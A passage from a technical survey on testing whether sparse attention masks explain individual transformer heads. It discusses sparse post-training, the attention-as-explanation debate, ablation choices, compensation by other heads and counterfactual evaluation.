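Comparing Stream's masks with dense attention would have been practical, since a dense attention grid for 20,000 tokens takes 0.8 GB per head in 16-bit numbers and the published figures already show dense patterns. Block recall would measure the losses from Stream's search. The fair reference is the $k$ blocks that an exhaustive search would pick using Stream's own score, the largest dot product, because any difference then comes from branches the search dropped. A full comparison would also include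 covered mass, with and without the sink, and output error, with separate scores for every head and for random and window masks of the same size.

The claims about thought anchors and needles allow more specific checks. For anchors, one can rank blocks by the attention they receive from later text, once under dense attention and once using the mask, and report the correlation between the rankings after removing the first block and the nearest neighbours. For needles, one can take the heads that put the most dense weight on the needle at answer time and count how many of their masks keep it. Good results would show that Stream finds where heads attend, but showing that the heads depend on those links requires interventions.

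### Training the model to be sparse

Another approach is to retrain the model until it uses only a few links, so that its own attention is easier to inspect. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by adding a gate to every link. For query $i$ and key $j$, with dense weight $p_{ij}$, the gate and the head output are

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_{ij}\, v_j$$

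The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the dot product into the probability that the gate is open. A closed gate removes the link. The remaining weights are not renormalised, so a head whose gates are all closed writes nothing.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's next-token loss at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\left[|A_l|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

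Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $|A_l|$ for the number of open gates in layer $l$. The training program automatically increases the pressure towards sparsity when the loss is below the target and reduces it when the loss is above. Each head can therefore keep as many links as a given text requires, unlike in Stream, where $k$ is fixed.

| Model | Training length | Loss before | Loss after | Links kept |
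|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 tokens | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The increase in OLMo's loss corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. Its scores on several standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the original.

These texts are very short, so Draye and colleagues also ran a preliminary test at 8,192 tokens. They trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same kind of long text, using 5 billion tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. It scored 0.919 on a needle test and 0.922 on passkey retrieval, against 0.918 and 0.925 for the dense version. This is encouraging, though both tests only measure retrieval of isolated facts. Draye and colleagues call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.

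They also tested their models causally by keeping only the most important heads or links for a task, freezing the rest, and counting how many were needed to account for 90% of each model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals. On a simple copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads, while the original needed 61. There is no comparable evidence for Stream's masks.

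But these results explain the retrained model, and retraining had moved much of the computation to other links and heads. Draye and colleagues compared the links in each head of the sparse GPT-2 with an equal number of the heaviest links in the corresponding dense head. The overlap, a form of top-k recall, was only 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models.

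The two models also differ in their attention sinks. The original GPT-2 puts much of its attention on the first token throughout its later layers, while the sparse version puts almost none there from layer 5 onwards. This fits the training experiment by Gu and colleagues, since a head that can close its gates doesn't need a sink.

Draye and colleagues don't regard the low overlap as a failure, because they set out to give the model simpler mechanisms rather than preserve the old ones. That makes sense for a developer willing to deploy the sparse version, since the links are then part of the model in use. Someone auditing an existing dense model can use a sparse copy to suggest which heads to examine, but each link needs testing again in the original because so few overlap.

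## Testing whether a mask explains a head

An explanation of an attention head can cover where the head reads, what it writes, and how its output affects the model's answer. Recall and covered mass are evidence about where it reads, and output error is evidence about what it writes. A claim about the answer requires intervening on the head, by changing only its links and checking whether the answer changes. Stream's acceptance rule uses an intervention on all heads at once, so it can't support a claim about any one of them.

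### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, three papers tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They mostly used recurrent networks, which process text word by word, with attention as one of the last steps before the prediction.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction. On film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of only 0.37 with a measure based on gradients, which show how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. In a simpler network that encodes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that were as different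 as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the final attention layer and rescaled the remaining weights. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed the predicted class more often than removing a random one, but in 84–90% of cases across datasets, neither removal changed it. Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, heaviest first, until the class changed. Ranking items by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by weight. Ranking by weight worked much better in models with no encoder, where each attended vector represents a single word.

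*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is mainly a reply to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a trained model computes its attention weights, so weights inserted by someone else for a single text don't describe anything the model would do. The average film review has about 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. They also retrained the models with equal weights in place of the learned ones. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

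In a stricter test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less from the original than those in Jain and Wallace's search. They then gave each model's weights, held fixed, to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the second model's, which suggests that the original weights captured something about which words matter. On one of the four datasets, however, the two sets of weights worked equally well.

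Both sides accept that different attention weights can produce the same prediction, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a mask explains a head. We can still make claims about where the dense head attends, because we can compute its weights directly. Serrano and Smith's results on encoders also apply to transformers, where the vector at each position after the first layer can contain information from earlier tokens. For example, a link to "Paris" may carry information about the sentence before it.

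*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that to find out which input words matter, researchers should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients. This is good advice for explaining a whole model's answer, but to support a claim about one head's links, researchers need to test those links. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from the dispute that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test causally.

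### Testing one head

Choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Then, with every other head dense:

1. Run the model normally and record $m_{\text{dense}}$.
2. Switch off the whole head and record $m_{\text{off}}$.
3. Keep only the links in the mask and record $m_{\text{keep}}$. This is the sufficiency test.
4. Remove only the links in the mask and record $m_{\text{cut}}$. This is the necessity test.
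5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control masks that keep the same number of links.

The results become shares of the head's effect:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{keep}} - m_{\text{off}}}{m_{\text{dense}} - m_{\text{off}}}, \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{m_{\text{dense}} - m_{\text{cut}}}{m_{\text{dense}} - m_{\text{off}}}$$

If switching off the head barely changes $m$, the denominator is close to zero and the shares are meaningless.

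If the kept links retain their dense weights and $m$ depends linearly on the head output, the two shares are equal, because keeping a set of links changes $m$ by the same amount as removing it, in the opposite direction. If the shares differ, the rest of the model responds nonlinearly or rescaling has changed the weights. For example, if two links carry the same fact and either is enough for the right answer, a mask that keeps only one of them can recover the whole effect, even though removing that link may change nothing.

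Masks that keep random keys, or a window plus the first tokens, are suitable controls here too. A stricter control keeps the same number of keys as the mask being tested, but different ones with about the same total attention weight, where such keys exist. This tests whether the content of the chosen keys matters beyond their weight.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily such tests go wrong, even for whole heads. Huang found existing code that was meant to switch off one head in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. The code zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads together, so it removed a little of many heads. The correct method intervenes before the output matrix. The two methods' estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.06, and their lists of the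 five most important heads had no heads in common.

Huang also recommends measuring log-probabilities rather than accuracy. GPT-2 small scored 0% on an arithmetic task, so its accuracy couldn't fall further, and 99.5% on a copying task, where its confidence could drop a lot without changing any answers. Huang chose the five most important heads for the copying task using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers.

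The effect was real but not clearly specific to copying. In a larger run, the extra damage to copying compared with arithmetic was no greater than one might expect from random heads (p = 0.27). Testing a mask on unrelated behaviour is therefore a useful addition to the five steps.

### The answer depends on what is being explained

The six-key example shows why the behaviour has to be chosen before the mask. Suppose the answer depends on only one entry of the head output, and switching off the head sets that entry to zero. With rescaled weights, masks A and B give:

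| Behaviour depends on | Dense | A = {1, 2, 3} | B = {1, 2, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0.33 | 0.28 (84% recovered) | 0.18 (55% recovered) |
| Second entry, the needle's fact | 0.70 | 0 (0% recovered) | 0.85 (122% recovered) |

Mask A better explains behaviour that uses the first entry, and mask B better explains behaviour that uses the second. Neither is the best mask for the head in general. Any deviation from 100% is an error, including B's 122%, which means that the mask makes the needle's effect stronger than it is in the dense head.

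For mask A, the result of the necessity test depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled. Removing the mask's three links without rescaling lowers the first entry from 0.33 to 0.10, so the links look important. With rescaling, the first entry rises to 0.59, which seems to show that the links suppressed the behaviour. The results differ because the removed links include the sink, which held 60% of the weight.

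### What replaces the dropped links

A test can leave the dropped links empty or fill them with something. There are four common choices:

- **Nothing.** The dropped links contribute zero and the kept links retain their dense weights.
- **Rescaled weights.** The dropped links' weight moves to the kept links.
- **An average.** Each dropped link contributes its average over many prompts.
- **Another prompt.** Each dropped link contributes what it did in a similar prompt with a different answer.

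Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights because an output much closer to zero than any in training could make the model behave unusually. But rescaling can also produce unusual outputs, such as when a mask drops a sink. Substituting averages or values from another prompt usually keeps the output closer to its normal range.

They also change what the test measures. Suppose a second prompt is identical to the six-key example, except that an ordinary token with the same weight replaces the needle. Its output is (0.40, 0), while the original's is (0.33, 0.70). The three masks now give:

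| Dropped links | A = {1, 2, 3} | B = {1, 2, 4} | C = {2, 3, 4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.23, 0) | (0.15, 0.70) | (0.23, 0.70) |
| Rescaled weights | (0.28, 0) | (0.18, 0.85) | (0.77, 2.33) |
| Another prompt | (0.40, 0) | (0.33, 0.70) | (0.33, 0.70) |

With values from the other prompt, B and C match the dense output exactly, as would a mask with only the needle. The test detects links that carry the difference between the two prompts, but not links that contribute the same thing to both. This suits needle tests, where the magic number is easy to change without altering any other token. Natural long texts rarely have such a close match, so an average is often more practical.

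*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measured how much these choices matter when testing circuits, which are sets of model parts thought to carry out a task. Its main example was a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study of that circuit had replaced everything outside it with averages and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

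Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did making replacements at every token position instead of only those the circuit left out. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which replaced individual connections at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100%. Even the number of prompts in the average changed the score.

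The order of averaging and dividing also changed the result. Suppose a head's effect is 10 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a mask gives 8 and 0.5. Averaging the effects first gives a share recovered of 84%, but averaging the two percentages gives 290%. Miller and colleagues found that some individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. It is safer to average the effects first and then show the spread across prompts, since a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

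They also studied a tiny transformer built by hand to compute the fraction of previous characters that are "x". One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to tell positions apart. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its values with those from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Whether the connection belongs to the correct circuit therefore depends on which replacement is used. They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

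Any report of the share a mask recovers should also state the replacement used and the set of prompts. Miller and colleagues also recommend testing a set of connections by intervening on the connections themselves. A mask is a claim about connections, so switching off whole heads is not enough to test it.

### When other heads compensate

Later heads can respond when an earlier one changes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this in *Copy Suppression* (2023), using the same name-completion task. Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads' contributions, later heads changed their own, which partly restored the answer.

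Some of these were backup heads, which started to copy the name. Others were negative heads, which normally reduce the model's confidence in a name that earlier heads have copied. With less copying to counteract, these heads reduced that confidence less. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads can therefore compensate for a missing head without doing the same job.

Compensation can hide a mask's errors and make necessary links look unnecessary. It also shrinks the head's measured total effect. If a head contributes 1.0 to the answer score and later heads make up 0.8 when it is turned off, the measured effect is 0.2. An error of 0.1 then changes the share of the effect recovered by 50 percentage points.

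One remedy is to measure the direct effect by holding all later components at their dense outputs and changing only what the head adds to the final prediction. This excludes compensation, but it also excludes any effect the head has by supplying information to later heads. A head in the middle of a model may act mostly through later heads, so it is best to report both the direct and the total effect.

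### A head that suppresses copying

McDougall and colleagues also ran one of the most complete tests of what a single head does. They studied L10H7, a negative head near the end of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

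The first test examined the head's weights to see whether the head attends to a word the model is about to predict and suppresses it. In a simplified setting where the head attends to a single word, that word was among the ten the head suppressed most for 85% of the vocabulary. When the model was about to predict a word, the head's strongest match was that word for 96% of the vocabulary.

They then ran a sufficiency test on ordinary web text. For each token, they kept the head's links to the 5% of source tokens that ranked as the most likely next tokens, based on the model's state just before the head. They replaced the contributions from all other source tokens with averages. With 500 tokens in the context, this keeps 25 links. They chose the mask from their hypothesis about what the head does, so a head with large weights on other tokens could fail the test.

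They compared next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified model, and used the head's direct effect as the baseline:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average KL divergence with the restricted head}}{\text{average KL divergence with the whole head replaced by its average}}$$

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Keep only the links to the predicted 5% | 95.2% |
| Keep all links, but only let each one suppress its own source word | 81.1% |
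| Both | 76.9% |

The first row tests only the mask, while the other two also restrict what the head can write. The combined result of 76.9% therefore tests a more specific claim than the 95.2% result.

These percentages look higher than they would on a linear scale because, for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's final scores. If 4.8% of the divergence remains, the remaining change in the scores is about 22% of the head's full effect. For the combined restriction, it is about 48%. This fits the paper's finding that the combined restriction explained only 45% of the head's effect when measured by the absolute change in prediction loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to words with very low probabilities, which can affect the loss without affecting the divergence much. The figure rose to 82% when gains and losses could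 cancel.

The controls also make the results less striking. McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 had the highest score under the combined restriction, but limiting either the links or the output alone also explained more than 50% of the effect of many other heads. A score of 60% would therefore be weak evidence of copy suppression. This control applies the same rule for choosing links to different heads. Keeping a random 5% of the links in L10H7 instead would show how much the rule contributes.

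The mask also does not fully explain why the head attends to those tokens, because the kept links retain their dense weights. In a separate test, the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the model's state that directly predicts each source word. This explained just 25% of the effect, which rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and adjusted the scores for each word. The study therefore gives good evidence about which links matter in L10H7, but weaker evidence about how the head finds them. GPT-2 small reads at most 1,024 tokens, so the test also does not show whether such a small share of links would be enough in a long context.

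### Cutting individual links

The necessity test is especially simple when a hypothesis names a single link. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models with one head per layer to close nested brackets of different types. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. In the standard models, the second-layer head put at least 98% of its attention weight on that bracket.

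In models trained on harder versions of the task, blocking this link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. The models' internal vectors also contained information about how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing it from the models trained on harder versions did not change their answers.

The random link is a weak control because almost any other link carries very little weight. Blocking the main link also forces the head to put its weight elsewhere, so the model may fail from receiving wrong information as well as from lacking the right information. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues ran the model on altered inputs and restored its normal internal state at different stages. Restoring it just before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it just after brought back all the correct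 answers. Together, the two tests strongly suggest that the model retrieves the bracket at this step. It is less clear whether larger models rely on single links to the same extent.

Work on larger tasks uses more carefully matched controls. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the attention links between a cultural item and its associated identity and, as a control, blocks the links between the same item and a different identity. The blocked weight moves to other links in both cases, so comparing the two results partly controls for rescaling.

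*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tests which route information takes when a model chooses between described options. In every head of four consecutive layers, it blocks one kind of link at a time, such as links from an option's marker to its name or to its description. Blocking other kinds of links in the same layers serves as a control. Blocking a link in all heads limits how much parallel heads can compensate, but the result then applies to the group of heads, not to any single head.

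A link may be necessary without doing what the explanation proposes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore adds a transfer test. It takes a head's output from a prompt that requires one operation and inserts it into a matched prompt that requires another. If the head carries the operation, the second prompt's answer should shift towards the first operation. The controls insert outputs from prompts with the same operation or the same answer, or apply random changes of the same size. For a mask, one could transfer only the contributions of the kept links and check whether they shift the answer as much as the head's whole output.

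### Forcing different evidence into view

In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead keep the prompt fixed and change which blocks of it sparse attention can see. Their masks apply to the whole model, but the design could also work for one head.

The first experiment used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two tasks, key-value retrieval and checking scientific claims. Sparse attention dropped 25% or 50% of the blocks, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, Ren and colleagues took 58–100 questions that the model normally answered correctly. They forced the model to attend to either the block with the right evidence or a block with wrong evidence, and measured the log-probability of a wrong answer minus that of the right one.

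Wrong evidence raised this margin by between 0.02 and 2.08 in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the confidence interval included zero in the other three. The largest increase multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the right one by eight. Replaying the model's original selection never changed an answer, so the replay method didn't cause the differences. This is good causal evidence that the visible blocks affect the answer. However, the experiment compares two forced selections and has no dense baseline, so it can't show how sparse attention differs from dense attention.

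A second experiment adds that baseline. Each prompt contains three 128-token cards that are identical except for one token. One card has the right answer's label, another has a wrong label, and the third has only filler. Ren and colleagues averaged over all six orders of the cards. In the sparse runs, they measured how much the margin rose when the model could see the wrong-label card instead of the filler card, with the rest of the selection unchanged. In the dense runs, they replaced the wrong label with filler. The table shows the sparse effect minus the dense effect, so a positive number means the wrong label had more influence under sparse attention.

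| Model and task | 25% of blocks dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, key-value retrieval | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, key-value retrieval | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, scientific claims | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scientific claims | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

Three planned tests that pooled the combinations showed no significant effect, with p-values of 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541. Ren and colleagues attribute this to effects of opposite sign cancelling out. Cancellation clearly occurs, but it may not be the whole reason. The eight figures for 25% and 50% average −0.29, which is not close to zero. If the pooled tests were one-sided, checking only for a positive effect as the follow-up tests did, a negative average would also give a high p-value. The breakdown by model and task came after the pooled tests failed, so it is exploratory.

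The forced selection in the sparse runs hides the right-answer card, which stays visible in the dense runs, so the difference between the two measurements includes the effect of hiding that card. The model's own selector often behaves differently from the forced selection. It kept the right and wrong cards equally often, about 75–79% of the time, and the filler card 47–67% of the time.

When passages of real evidence replaced single labels, all eight estimates were negative, between −0.36 and −2.15, though each used only 16 questions. In a separate test, deleting stored keys and values made two models about 1 to 16 percentage points less likely to adopt wrong answers from misleading passages. Sparse attention reduced the influence of misleading content in these tests, but the single-label results show that it can also increase that influence.

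Ren and colleagues also tried to show that lost connections between blocks explain the weaker influence. They ran Qwen3-8B densely but prevented the wrong-label card from exchanging information with any other block. The card's effect fell from 4.48 to zero, largely because of the design, since a card with no path to the answer can't affect it. A more informative test would cut the card's links to intermediate blocks but keep its direct links to the question and answer, then cut the direct links and keep the intermediate ones.

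The method can be applied to one head by leaving all other heads dense and giving the chosen head a fixed set of blocks plus one that varies. The varying block can contain the needle, a similar distractor or filler. All three masks keep the same number of links, and the prompt never changes. If the answer shifts only when the mask includes the needle block, and the shift is close to the head's effect under dense attention, the needle's links are a good explanation of the head's contribution to that answer.
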